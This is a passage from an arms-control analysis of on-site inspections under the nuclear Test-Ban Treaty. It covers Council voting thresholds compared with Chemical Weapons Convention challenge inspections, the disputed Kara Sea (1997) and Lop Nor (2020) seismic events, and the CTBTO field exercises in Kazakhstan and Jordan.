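| Approval by three-quarters | India and Pakistan, as one option | 39 members to vote yes | 13 not to vote yes |
| Approval by two-thirds | China, Russia, Israel | 34 to vote yes | 18 not to vote yes |
| Approval by 30 votes | The final treaty | 30 to vote yes | 22 not to vote yes |
| Approval by a simple majority | Ramaker's drafts, accepted by the United States | 26 to vote yes | 26 not to vote yes |
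| Blocking by three-quarters | Iran's draft, for the first phase | 13 not to vote against | 39 to vote against |

The compromise required four more votes to approve an inspection than Ramaker's draft did, but it gave China nothing close to a veto. Even if China were on the Council and could vote, it would need 21 other members to withhold their support to block an inspection. In return for its concession, the United States got strict deadlines for starting an inspection and a switch to a blocking rule after the first progress report.

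The value of each vote also depends on who sits on the Council. The original plan was for 45 seats, of which 30 would have been two-thirds. African and European delegations pressed for more seats, and the number rose to 51. The five recognized nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan all wanted permanent seats on a body that might one day judge them. As a compromise, the treaty reserves some seats in each region for states with nuclear capabilities. The states most likely to face an inspection request could therefore expect to sit on the Council continuously, without a formal privilege that other governments would have resented.

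The rule that the accuser and the accused take part "without voting" may apply only to states without a seat on the Council. The FAS analysis explains the rule only as a way for those states to present their case, and does not mention Council members losing a vote.

### The chemical weapons rule

Many of the same diplomats had recently finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects of a violation. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to block it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention.

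This rule came out of an argument in which the United States changed sides. In 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty with inspections "anytime, anywhere". Some observers thought this was a pose to embarrass the Soviet Union, which seemed certain to refuse. In 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, indicated he would accept. American intelligence agencies, defense officials and chemical companies then had to consider what inspectors might see in the United States, and in July 1991 Washington proposed a much slower and weaker procedure. China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously approved of it, while Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands opposed it.

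The discovery that Iraq had evaded nuclear inspectors moved most governments toward stronger inspection powers. Australia then proposed a compromise that included British ideas for managed access and for discouraging frivolous requests, and the United States accepted it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has an Executive Council of 41 members, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*. An accused state needs the votes of three-quarters of them, or 31 members, to stop an inspection.

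| | Test-ban treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the Council to decide | 96 hours | 12 hours |
| Result if nobody votes | No inspection | Inspection |
| Votes the accuser needs | 30 of 51 | None |
| Votes the accused state needs | None | 31 of 41 |
| Members who can decide the matter by not voting | 22, against the inspection | 11, in favor of it |

Suppose about a third of each Council's members support the accuser, a third support the accused state and a third abstain. On the test-ban Council, the accuser has 17 votes, 13 short of the 30 it needs for an inspection. On the chemical weapons Council, the accused state has about 14 votes, 17 short of the 31 it needs to block one, so the inspection goes ahead. The Convention also bars both states in the dispute from taking part in the decision. If both have seats, the accused state needs 31 of the remaining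 39 votes, so nine abstentions are enough to prevent a block. Some proposals for AI agreements go further and would start an inspection automatically when a specified signal appears.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The rule strongly favors the accuser, yet no member had requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any member used the Convention's separate procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons. By late 2026, no request for a challenge inspection had become public.

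Accusations of chemical weapons violations have been common. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers requesting an inspection after a gas attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018. Its subtitle calls this "uncharted territory". *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, 2026), a memo from a Washington advocacy group, reports that the United States, Israel and several allies believe Iran has long had an illegal chemical weapons program. Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 Russian breaches since 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

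One explanation is deterrence. Johnson compares challenge inspections to random drug tests for athletes, which can discourage cheating because they might come at any time. If deterrence worked perfectly, nobody would need to request an inspection. It may have discouraged some secret programs, but it cannot explain why governments that accuse other members of breaking the Convention still don't request inspections. A threat that nobody has carried out in almost three decades also probably deters less than it once did.

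Fear of retaliation fits those cases better, and the blocking rule may make the problem worse. If the United States demanded an inspection of a Russian laboratory, Russia could demand one of an American laboratory the next day, and Washington would have 12 hours to find 31 votes against it. An approval rule would protect Washington much better, because Russia would have to win a majority for its request. Governments have little reason to admit to this fear, so direct evidence for it is scarce. But the American retreat of 1991 shows that at least one major power became less keen on easy inspections once it seriously expected to receive them.

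An accuser may also fear that inspectors would find nothing. Intelligence agencies can be confident that a country has a program without knowing which building to search, and the staff of a small laboratory may be able to move or clean its equipment before inspectors arrive. The accuser might then have exposed its sources for nothing, and the accused state could cite the result as proof of its innocence.

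The best-documented explanation is that members have easier alternatives. The OPCW says that members have asked it for improvised missions instead, and lists operations in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. In 2025 it was setting up a special office to run them. Governments have handled other disputes themselves. Britain welcomed talks between the United States and Sudan about reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan, and the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* called on Sudan to publish the results of its own investigation. Russia also makes accusations against Ukraine. *Следствие везли* (Фенин, 2026), published in the newspaper Izvestia in November 2026, reports that Moscow expected a visit by OPCW experts in 2027. The visit can hardly be a challenge inspection, given such a long wait.

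The clearest example is the case of Alexei Navalny, who survived the 2020 poisoning but later died in prison. In a statement to the Council, France (2026) said that it and four other European countries believed someone had poisoned him with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, and that only the Russian state had both the means and the motive. On 5 March 2026 the five countries used the Convention's clarification procedure to question Russia. Russia replied eight days later (OPCW, *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation*, 2026), and in May France wrote to the Council about the case again (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026).

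Any of the five could have demanded an inspection without needing any votes in favor. But Navalny had been dead for two years, and an inspection would have needed a specific place to search. A formal question took less effort and carried less risk, but it let Russia decide what to disclose.

In October 2025 the OPCW's Director-General told the Council that the Secretariat cannot open an investigation itself and that only member states can act on credible allegations (OPCW, 2025). The Secretariat trains for challenge inspections, but many members have neglected their own preparations and do not seem to expect inspectors soon. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the Secretariat where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had provided no information about the radio frequencies a team could use.

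The chemical weapons record suggests that a lower threshold would not be enough to make governments request inspections under the test ban. But requests might still be more likely under the test ban than under the chemical weapons treaty. A nuclear explosion has a time and an approximate place, and the shared network may record it for every member to see. An accuser would not have to guess which building to search, and might not have to reveal any secret intelligence. Retaliation would also be harder, because the accused state would need a suspicious event in the accuser's country and 30 votes of its own, rather than just the name of a laboratory there.

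## Two real alarms without an inspection: the Kara Sea and Lop Nor

In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon at its Arctic test site. In February 2026, the United States accused China of a secret test in 2020, near its desert site at Lop Nor (also spelled Lop Nur). Each case involved a small seismic event, and Russia and China both denied the charges. Nobody could request an inspection, because the treaty was not in force, but officials and seismologists have published enough to show roughly what a request would have contained.

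### The Kara Sea, 16 August 1997

The event happened at 02:11 GMT near Novaya Zemlya, the islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons underground until 1990. A prototype data center in Arlington, Virginia, was processing the monitoring data, and its software located the event about an hour later. Within days, the center's analysts placed the event under the Kara Sea, close to the automatic location. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) puts the event at about magnitude 3.5 and about 100 kilometers from the test site.

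The suspicion became public only after that, on 28 August, when the Washington Times reported that US officials suspected a nuclear test. Spokesmen for the State and Defense Departments soon described the event as having "explosive characteristics", and there were also reports of increased activity at the test site. Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, called the event an ordinary earthquake. According to the Arms Control Association, he said the work at the site consisted of "hydrodynamic experiments", which use no fissile material and which the treaty allows. A ministry spokesman told the environmental group Bellona (1997) that the event had reached only 1 or 2 on the Richter scale. That was far too low, since the event's magnitude of 3.5 means ground motion about 30 times stronger than a magnitude of 2, but he was right that it had happened under the sea.

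The location was the best evidence against a test. Ringdal (1997), at the Norwegian seismology organization NORSAR, put the event at 72.51° N, 57.55° E, at least 100 kilometers from the test site, with a margin of error of about 10 kilometers. He warned that the true error might differ, but it would have had to be ten times larger for the event to have been at the site.

Other seismologists checked the distance by comparing two kinds of wave. Compressional waves travel faster than shear waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. At a research station in northern Finland, the gap was about eight seconds longer than for a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, a study of recordings from this station and one other, concludes that the source was more than 100 kilometers southeast of the site.

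The sea there is about 400 meters deep. Richards and Kim argue that a nuclear test in such a place is not credible without other evidence, such as underwater sound, radioactivity or a huge drilling operation. Their argument is persuasive partly because it does not rely on telling an explosion from an earthquake by the shape of the seismic waves, which proved much harder.

Explosions usually produce weaker shear waves, relative to their compressional waves, than earthquakes do. The difference is clearest at high frequencies, which fade with distance, and the nearest monitoring station was out of operation that day. Richards and Kim found an earthquake-like ratio in recordings from the Finnish station, which was not part of the treaty's network. They also pointed to an aftershock about four hours later, which would have been unlikely after a small explosion. But Ringdal (1998) reported that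 NORSAR still could not classify the event with confidence. Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, noted that its depth could not be determined from the stations used in the standard bulletins, and asked whether it could have been an underwater explosion. They assembled a fuller set of recordings to investigate.

Most specialists judged the event a small earthquake, and the Federation of American Scientists described a strong consensus among experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada. The CIA ruled out a nuclear explosion and put the event 130 kilometers from the test site, but did not decide whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. According to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), the US government took more than two months to reach that conclusion.

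### Lop Nor, 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock. His speech, circulated as the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), gives no place, hour or seismic data.

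The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had not detected any event with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion at that time, and that later analysis had not changed that finding. GMA News reported that China's disarmament ambassador did not directly address the charge in the room. On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said the CTBTO's statement fully showed that the accusation was groundless. He accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

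Outside experts had little to work with while they knew only the date. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, searched earthquake databases and found no event at the site that day. The one event they found, of magnitude 4.1, was about 200 kilometers away. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed three days of monitoring data because he could not tell which time zone the date referred to. His software, which looks for signals similar to those of earlier events, found 30 small events across the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June. The timing of the 30 events suggested that most came from mining and other industry, but no analyst had reviewed them.

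On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, supplied the missing details, giving the time as 09:18 GMT and the magnitude as 2.75, as recorded at the monitoring station in Makanchi, Kazakhstan (Hudson Institute, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty*, 2026). He saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion, and he ruled out both an earthquake and the staggered charges of a mine blast.

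The CTBTO then said that its network had detected two very small events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart, but that their cause could not be determined with confidence from these data alone. This doesn't contradict its first statement, since a station can detect a signal too weak to identify. The CTBTO says it can identify events consistent with a nuclear test from about 500 tons of TNT upward, and these two were far below that. Li therefore claimed too much, because a network that cannot identify small tests cannot show that none took place.

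Independent seismologists were more cautious than either government. NORSAR found strong compressional waves relative to shear waves, which fits an explosion, but warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when there is only one good station. It could neither confirm nor refute the allegation, according to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, says in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a chemical explosion of only a few tons could have caused the shaking. According to the same article, two closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity it created, or from earthquakes.

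The claim of decoupling makes the allegation harder to test. NORSAR's Ben Dando told NPR that a nuclear explosion of this magnitude would have yielded perhaps tens of tons, but hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if it took place in a large cavity (NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). Liang cites a National Academies estimate that a cavity in rock would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, and one in salt by a factor of up to 70. Without knowing whether there was a cavity, nobody can tell from the signal whether a test was very small or dozens of times larger.

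### What the requests would have contained

The table fills in the main technical items that the treaty requires, using what is public now. A government may have had more.

| Required item | Kara Sea | Lop Nor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | Strong: 72.51° N, 57.55° E | Weak: near 40.65° N, 89.22° E and 41.08° N, 89.63° E |
| Margin of error | Strong: about 10 km | Weak: none published |
| Depth | Weak: the early data could not fix it | Weak: none published |
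| Time | Strong: 02:11 GMT | Strong: 09:18 GMT |
| Environment | Strong: under the sea, which counts against a test | Weak: underground, with a cavity that the US alleges |
| Data | Strong on location, weaker on cause | Weak: one good station, two small signals |

The Kara Sea request would have looked stronger, but its precise location would have undermined the accusation. A circle with a radius of 10 kilometers covers about 314 square kilometers, so it would have fitted easily into an inspection area of 1,000 square kilometers. However, that area can be at most 50 kilometers across, and the test site was at least 100 kilometers away. Inspectors would have searched the seabed without getting near the activity that had raised suspicion. The request might also have led to a dispute over whose territory this was, because the event was several tens of kilometers offshore and a state's territorial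 sea normally ends after about 22.

At Lop Nor the published coordinates are about 59 kilometers apart, so one inspection area could not include both points. Both are also roughly 130 to 140 kilometers from the site's tunnels, based on the tunnel location given in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, a study of a later event, so an area drawn around either point would miss the tunnels. But the coordinates were published without a margin of error, so nobody outside the governments concerned can say whether the source was at the test site or far from it.

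The United States could have proposed its own coordinates. Yeaw said only that the explosion was "right near" the site, and he declined to tell NPR whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. To request an inspection under the treaty, it would have had to hand over all the data the request relied on. If its confidence comes from intercepted messages or a spy, it probably could not have used that evidence. Council members would then have judged a much weaker case than the one that convinced American officials.

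### Activity at a known test site

An ambiguous signal is more suspicious if it seems to come from a place where people have been digging tunnels. The State Department had said in 2019 that China probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, without concluding that it had broken the ban. A year later it complained that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis from the Polish institute PISM. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear program at the Carnegie Endowment, told NPR that he took the US claim seriously, partly because Lop Nor had been very active for many years.

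That is a reasonable but weak ground for suspicion, because permitted work can look much the same from above. The United States explodes small amounts of plutonium in tunnels at its former test site, without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Straits Times (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the United States also set off chemical explosives underground, to get better at spotting small nuclear tests. A foreign analyst could easily see tunnels, trucks and cables, and perhaps a seismic signal, even though no violation had occurred.

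Constant activity also makes coincidences likely. If a site is visibly busy for half the year, about half of nearby earthquakes will happen while it is busy. Activity that is unusual for the site and occurs at the right time is stronger evidence about a particular signal. At Lop Nor the timing is not much help, because some of the shafts and tunnel work that analysts now cite date from after June 2020. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They call this inconclusive, since the site is large and a test in a tunnel might leave nothing visible.

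Earthquakes also occur at and near nuclear test sites. Richards and Kim mention one of magnitude 4 directly under the Nevada test site on 12 September 1997, less than a month after the Kara Sea event. In February 2022 an earthquake of magnitude 4.8 occurred about 25 kilometers from Lop Nor's tunnels. Seismologists could identify it as an earthquake because it was strong and its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. A natural event of magnitude 2.75 in the same place would be much harder to distinguish from a test.

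### Waiting for better analysis

Richards and Kim recognized in 1997 that governments might have to decide quickly about a suspicious event, although the best data might arrive days or weeks later. The delay can be much longer. After an earlier disturbance near Novaya Zemlya, on 1 August 1986, attempts to identify the source from nearby stations failed. Three years later, Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall (1989), in *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya*, used recordings from distant stations to show that it was an earthquake 24 kilometers deep.

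Xenon-133, a radioactive gas released by nuclear explosions, mostly decays within weeks. If the United States had requested an inspection on 28 August 1997, and every step had taken the maximum time, inspectors would have started work 21 days after the event, when about 6% of any xenon-133 would have been left. If the United States had first waited two months for its own agencies to agree, about 0.01% would have been left.

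But much of the delay in 1997 was not scientific. Analysts had located the event offshore within days, before the suspicion became public. Richards and Kim report that the director of the prototype center had permission to present its data to a research meeting on 25 September but then lost that permission, probably for bureaucratic reasons. A government that waited a few days for the analysts' location would have lost less than half the xenon and could have avoided requesting an inspection in the wrong place.

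At Lop Nor, more than five and a half years passed between the event and the public accusation. By then, xenon-133 and argon-37 would have decayed below measurable levels, and any aftershocks would have long since stopped. Inspectors could still look for a cavity or damaged rock, and drilling might reach longer-lived radioactive debris, but they would need to know where to drill. PISM concludes that the time elapsed and the lack of an inspection make it hard to settle the dispute objectively in favor of either government.

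Seismic recordings can be kept, unlike gas. Paul Richards, one of the seismologists who studied the Kara Sea event, told Science that data from China's own earthquake network, which is largely closed to outsiders, could settle the matter. If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could have asked China for those recordings under the consultation procedure and expected an answer within 48 hours. Only about a quarter of the xenon would have decayed in that time. China might have refused, but a refusal to release ordinary earthquake data would have given the Council something to weigh besides a faint signal from one station.

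## The 2008 field exercise in Kazakhstan

Nobody has carried out an inspection under the treaty, so exercises are the best evidence of what inspectors could find at a place like Lop Nor. In September 2008 the CTBTO held the first exercise to combine nearly all the parts of an inspection. It took place at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union set off 456 nuclear explosions between 1949 and 1989, 340 of them underground. The fullest account is *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*, a report from the site in Arms Control Today.

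### A request that had already succeeded

For a month, the exercise treated this part of Kazakhstan as Arcania, a fictional state that said it had closed its nuclear test site in 1989. According to the script, the monitoring network recorded an event of magnitude 4.05 in the middle of the old test area on 22 August. Arcania said it was an earthquake. Fiducia, a rival neighbor, did not believe this and requested an inspection.

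Fiducia also had its own evidence: it had seen more military activity near the site and had detected radioactive caesium-137 a few days after the event (Johnson 2008, *Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania*). This was a stronger case than the one the United States has made public about Lop Nor, where the ground motion was about 20 times weaker. But caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so a trace near an old test site could easily have come from old tests.

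In the script, the Executive Council approved the request on 27 August, before the inspectors left for Arcania. The exercise therefore could not show whether 30 governments would vote for an inspection on this evidence.

The inspection area measured 25 by 40 kilometers, or 1,000 square kilometers, the maximum the treaty allows. Up to 40 inspectors worked there at a time, using ten techniques and about 50 tons of equipment. The CTBTO spent about $6 million, the European Union gave about $900,000 more, and eight states provided equipment.

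The inspection lasted 23 days, with fieldwork on only 17 of them, although the treaty allows up to 130 days. For safety reasons, Kazakhstan limited fieldwork to six hours a day, so each inspector could spend at most about 100 hours in the field. Wang Jun, the CTBTO official who led the inspectors, complained to Arms Control Today that they were "pressed for time and extended for space".

### What earlier exercises had left out

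The CTBTO had already practiced separate parts of an inspection, including in Kazakhstan in 1999, 2002 and 2005 (CTBTO, 2008). American and Russian experts had tried a broader exercise in 1998, but only on paper. *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises* (Filarowski, 1998) explains that the United States wanted to understand how inspectors would work and what an inspection would mean for its own defense and nuclear sites. An earlier game with only American players had shown that the planned equipment list allowed too few seismic stations and radiation detectors, but it had not explored managed access or the techniques of the continuation period.

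In October 1998, American and Russian teams met in Snezhinsk, a Russian nuclear weapons center. Each team wrote a scenario for the other to inspect, with a hidden nuclear explosion in an area where mining could be an innocent explanation. The Americans first placed sensors at five suspicious sites, all of them wrong. The Russians spread 30 sensors over a grid and quickly picked up aftershocks, but the sensors were too far apart to locate the source well. Both teams eventually found the explosion.

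The inspectors had a fairly easy task. The inspected side cooperated in both games, and the Americans learned only afterward that the Russians would have closed some areas to them. In both scripts, argon-37 also reached the surface within weeks, although in reality this may take months. As in 2008, the Council's approval was scripted, with 32 votes for one request and 31 for the other.

In the games, the Americans wanted to spread the treaty's 12 hours of survey flights over several days, but the evaluators thought the negotiators had meant a single early flight, apart from stops for fuel. The evaluators recommended that governments settle the question before the treaty took effect. Arcania used the single-flight argument against the inspectors ten years later.

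No US officials went to Kazakhstan for the exercise, though a few independent American experts did. The Bush administration had been boycotting the Vienna talks on inspections and withholding money for this work since 2001.

### Searching a thousand square kilometers

Arcania's representatives were difficult from the start, declaring a no-fly zone and a low-flight zone and saying that the treaty entitled the inspectors to only one flight. When the team reached its camp, Arcania's equipment specialist found broken seals on the containers and insisted on checking the contents. Johnson reports that the checks continued the next morning and delayed the first flight. Rain and strong wind then grounded the helicopter for several days.

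The first ground teams went out about 13 days after the supposed explosion, by which time most of any xenon-133 would have decayed. The camp was at least four hours' drive from the nearest town, and modern generators kept failing on the local diesel fuel, cutting off the electricity. John Walker, the British arms control expert who led the Arcanian side, told a reporter that the organizers wanted to see how such problems affected the inspectors' work (AP's *Exercise aims for system to detect nuclear blasts*).

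The inspectors tried to survey the whole area before examining particular places. They looked for unusual objects and measured radiation from a helicopter, while ground teams set up 28 small groups of seismic sensors to listen for aftershocks. Wang said these covered 80 to 90% of the area. The sensors were sensitive enough to locate some small blasts, each equivalent to only kilograms of dynamite, that local people apparently set off at the edge of the area. The radiation teams found several hotspots, but *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania* (Johnson, 2008) reports that most seemed to come from old tests.

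The organizers planted about a dozen anomalies, and the inspectors found most of them. Trucks and trailers stood by a borehole where nobody was building anything. Elsewhere, someone had scraped the ground, and a new-looking concrete platform about four meters across covered another borehole. There were also an orange trailer and a tent with no obvious purpose in such a remote place.

The inspectors sent their progress report on 12 September. The first phase was supposed to narrow the search, but they refused to rule out any part of the area. They had no seismic evidence of where the event had happened, and they could not tell whether the objects they had seen were connected. They named three places to examine first and continued the inspection, to the annoyance of the Arcanian officials. Their caution seems reasonable, because about 30 old boreholes lay in the area and finding odd objects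 in one place was no reason to rule out another.

The continuation period began on 14 September, and the inspectors could now use more intrusive techniques to look underground. These are slow and cover little ground, so the earlier findings had to guide them. The CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08)* describes the main ones:

- ground-penetrating radar, which reached down about five meters;
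- magnetic measurements, taken by hand and with an instrument hanging from the helicopter;
- electrical currents sent through the ground, for depths of up to 100 meters;
- artificial electromagnetic fields, for depths of 500 meters or more.

The inspectors detected the effects of real underground tests from decades earlier with these techniques, including changes in the groundwater, which is good evidence that the instruments work. But they knew where many of the old boreholes were, and a state hiding a new test would try to leave no such clue. Inspectors also cannot tell from a cavity or disturbed groundwater when an explosion took place, so at an old test site they would still need short-lived gases or fresh debris to show that one had happened recently.

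### Real and invented results

The exercise mixed real measurements with made-up ones, because nobody could set off a nuclear explosion for the inspectors to find.

| Activity | Real | Invented or ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual search | Old craters and boreholes | About a dozen planted anomalies |
| Listening for aftershocks | The sensors and the small local blasts | The event of 22 August |
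| Radiation surveys | Contamination from Soviet tests | The caesium release in the script |
| Air and soil samples | Air collection and practice with the equipment | Results of the analysis; the hosts banned soil sampling |
| Underground surveys | Effects of Soviet tests | A recent explosion |
| Drilling | None | Ruled out because each hole costs several million dollars |

Accounts of the air sampling differ. According to the CTBTO, inspectors pumped air from holes one meter deep and tested it for argon-37 in a field laboratory, using a mobile Chinese detector. Arms Control Today reports that inspectors were allowed to collect air but not to analyze it, and that the controllers made up the results. Perhaps the inspectors ran the equipment as practice and then received invented readings.

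The search for aftershocks had a similar problem. Johnson reports that the inspectors found none to support Arcania's claim of an earthquake. But the earthquake was fictional too, so there were no real aftershocks to detect. Unless the controllers supplied simulated ones, the lack of aftershocks could not help the inspectors tell an earthquake from an explosion.

The exercise could not establish Wang's claim, made to Arms Control Today, that the team would have found any relevant radioactive substances if they had been there. The team's radiation surveys matched one made just before the exercise, which shows that the team could measure existing contamination. Finding a small amount of gas above a well-sealed new explosion would be much harder.

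### The restricted site

The most serious dispute was about an area that Arcania had kept closed since the first day. Arcania said the area was part of a firing range and unsafe because workers were still clearing unexploded ammunition. It was also inside the no-fly zone. After several rounds of negotiation, Arcania let the inspectors fly over the zone with radiation detectors, but without cameras or binoculars. According to Johnson, there was even talk of covering the helicopter's windows.

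On 15 September Arcania announced that the clearance was finished and opened the area for the first time. At the same time it declared a restricted-access site of two by two kilometers, the largest single site the treaty allows. Walker said the reasons concerned national security and had nothing to do with the inspection. He also limited the inspectors to the northern part of the surrounding area, set a 500-meter limit along three sides of the restricted site, and told them which routes to use.

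Wang accepted the restricted site but not the extra limits. He argued that Arcania had no right to decide where inspectors could go outside that site. Walker said his defense department had given him strict orders, and told Wang to "take it or leave it". Wang replied that Arcania was breaking the treaty and that his team would pack up the next day.

Both men could find some support in the treaty. It limits the size of restricted sites, and those limits would mean little if a state could close as much land around them as it liked. But it also gives the inspected state the final decision on access.

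That evening, Wang discussed the deadlock by teleconference with someone playing the CTBTO's Director-General. He then met Walker in private and proposed another helicopter flight with radiation detectors, this time over the restricted site. Walker agreed, and the inspection continued.

The compromise suited both sides because a radiation detector could check for contamination without revealing what equipment Arcania was hiding. But the check could not settle the matter, because a deep explosion may leave no detectable radiation at the surface.

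The inspectors' threat to leave may also have worked better in the exercise than it would against a violator. An innocent state wants the inspectors to stay so that their report can clear it. A state that had carried out a test might be glad to see them go, since it might prefer being criticized for obstructing them to having them find a radioactive sample.

On 21 September, near the end of the exercise, Walker invited Wang into the restricted site to see the orange trailer and tent, but kept him at a distance. When Wang asked for a sample, Walker collected soil himself and handed it over. In a real dispute, a sample taken by the accused state would be weak evidence of its innocence, especially if its officials had chosen the spot.

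### An earthquake during preparations for a test

Arcania had told the truth about the earthquake, but it had also been preparing a nuclear test when the earthquake struck. The orange trailer was meant for the instruments that would control the test. The tent covered the borehole, and a cable trench ran from there to the trailer.

The treaty does not forbid such preparations, because the governments negotiating it thought a ban would be too difficult to verify. Walker was therefore right, at least on a narrow reading, that Arcania's secrets had nothing to do with the purpose of the inspection, which was to find out whether an explosion had taken place.

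Wang called the scenario "very dubious" and raised two reasonable objections. The organizers had told his team to look for signs of an explosion, but hid something the inspection system was not designed to detect. Most nuclear-armed states also still maintain their test sites, so inspectors could find similar equipment at a real site when no test was about to happen.

Walker replied that a real inspection might well have nothing to find. The team would still have to identify everything that looked relevant, investigate it and decide whether it mattered, so false leads were a fair part of the test. Malcolm Coxhead, who led the work on the inspection manual but did not help write the scenario, said the organizers had found it harder than expected to create a game that was both credible and interesting.

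Walker's defense is convincing about training, because inspectors need practice in following up suspicious objects that turn out not to be evidence of a violation. But the inspectors had no recent explosion to find, so the exercise could not test whether they would detect a hidden one, which is the main thing an outsider would want to know. The CTBTO's *Integrated on-site inspection exercise in Kazakhstan reaches a successful conclusion* therefore goes too far in claiming that the exercise provided further proof that the treaty can be verified.

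The case against Arcania rested on the kind of coincidence that is likely at a busy test site. The extra military activity was probably connected with the planned test, not the earthquake. Arcania's secrecy made the accusation seem more likely. Its officials did have something important to hide, and someone who saw them block roads and flights could easily have concluded that they were hiding an explosion.

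Inspectors in this position would also have to decide how much to report. If they described a tent over a borehole and a trench for cables, every member state would read about it, and Fiducia would learn a military secret from an inspection it had obtained for another reason. If they left this out, they might withhold the only warning of a future test that would break the treaty. In Wang's view, inspectors present facts in the final report and give no definite judgment on the event, but they would still have to decide which facts to include.

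In the exercise, the inspectors reported no evidence of a recent explosion. Wang and the Arcanian representative both signed the findings, but only to acknowledge what the document contained. Signing did not commit either side to accepting it.

### The unfinished manual

The treaty sets out the main rights and deadlines, but inspectors also need detailed procedures. Governments have been negotiating an operational manual setting out those procedures since the 1990s. The UN's *On-site inspection operational manual* (1998) is a 68-page early draft of one chapter. By 2005 the whole draft had grown to 766 pages, and many disagreements remained. Coxhead tried to speed up the work with simpler model texts, including the CTBTO's 252-page *Model text for the draft OSI Operational Manual* (2008).

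For the exercise, governments agreed on a test manual of only 174 pages, with just a few disputed passages. Several of them made clear that they were not giving up their objections to the real one. The players soon ran into questions that neither the manual nor the treaty answered clearly:

- May the inspected state comment on the progress report before it goes to Vienna?
- If inspectors accidentally record something outside their mandate, must they delete all the data from that mission or only the extra information?

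The second question would matter a lot in a case like Arcania's. A photograph of the orange trailer might show preparations that the treaty allows, but it might also help inspectors rule out an explosion at the same borehole. If they had to delete everything from the mission, a state could remove useful evidence by pointing to one secret in the picture.

The exercise also gave governments a reason to drop a proposed ban on satellite navigation. Some wanted the ban because satellite navigation would let inspectors record the exact location of sensitive buildings. The inspectors in Kazakhstan used it throughout without any trouble, and Arms Control Today points out that many mobile phones already had it and that anyone could find good satellite images online.

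A leaked American cable from 2009, published by Scoop, shows that diplomats still disagreed about other matters, including how inspectors should mark boundaries on the ground. Iran asked whether both sides would have to agree before anyone placed a marker, while Britain wanted to leave the inspectors as much flexibility as possible. In May 2011 experts were still working on the list of equipment for the first phase, according to the CTBTO's *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19* (2011). Walker saw clear improvements in the next large exercise, in 2014, according to the news agency IPS. But better fieldwork cannot settle what the inspectors are allowed to do, and the manual cannot receive final approval until the first conference of the treaty's members, which cannot meet until the treaty enters into force.

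## The field exercises in Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026

The script for the 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan did not include a nuclear explosion for the inspectors to find. In the script the CTBTO used in Jordan in 2014, the accused state was guilty, and the inspectors found strong evidence against it. The Jordan exercise is therefore the better test of what an inspection can find, although the organizers had to create the evidence. A third exercise, in Namibia, ended on 20 November 2026.

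### The case against Maridia

*Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby 2015) gives the fullest account of the Jordan exercise. Jenifer Mackby, who had been secretary of the treaty negotiations, attended the exercise as a technical observer.

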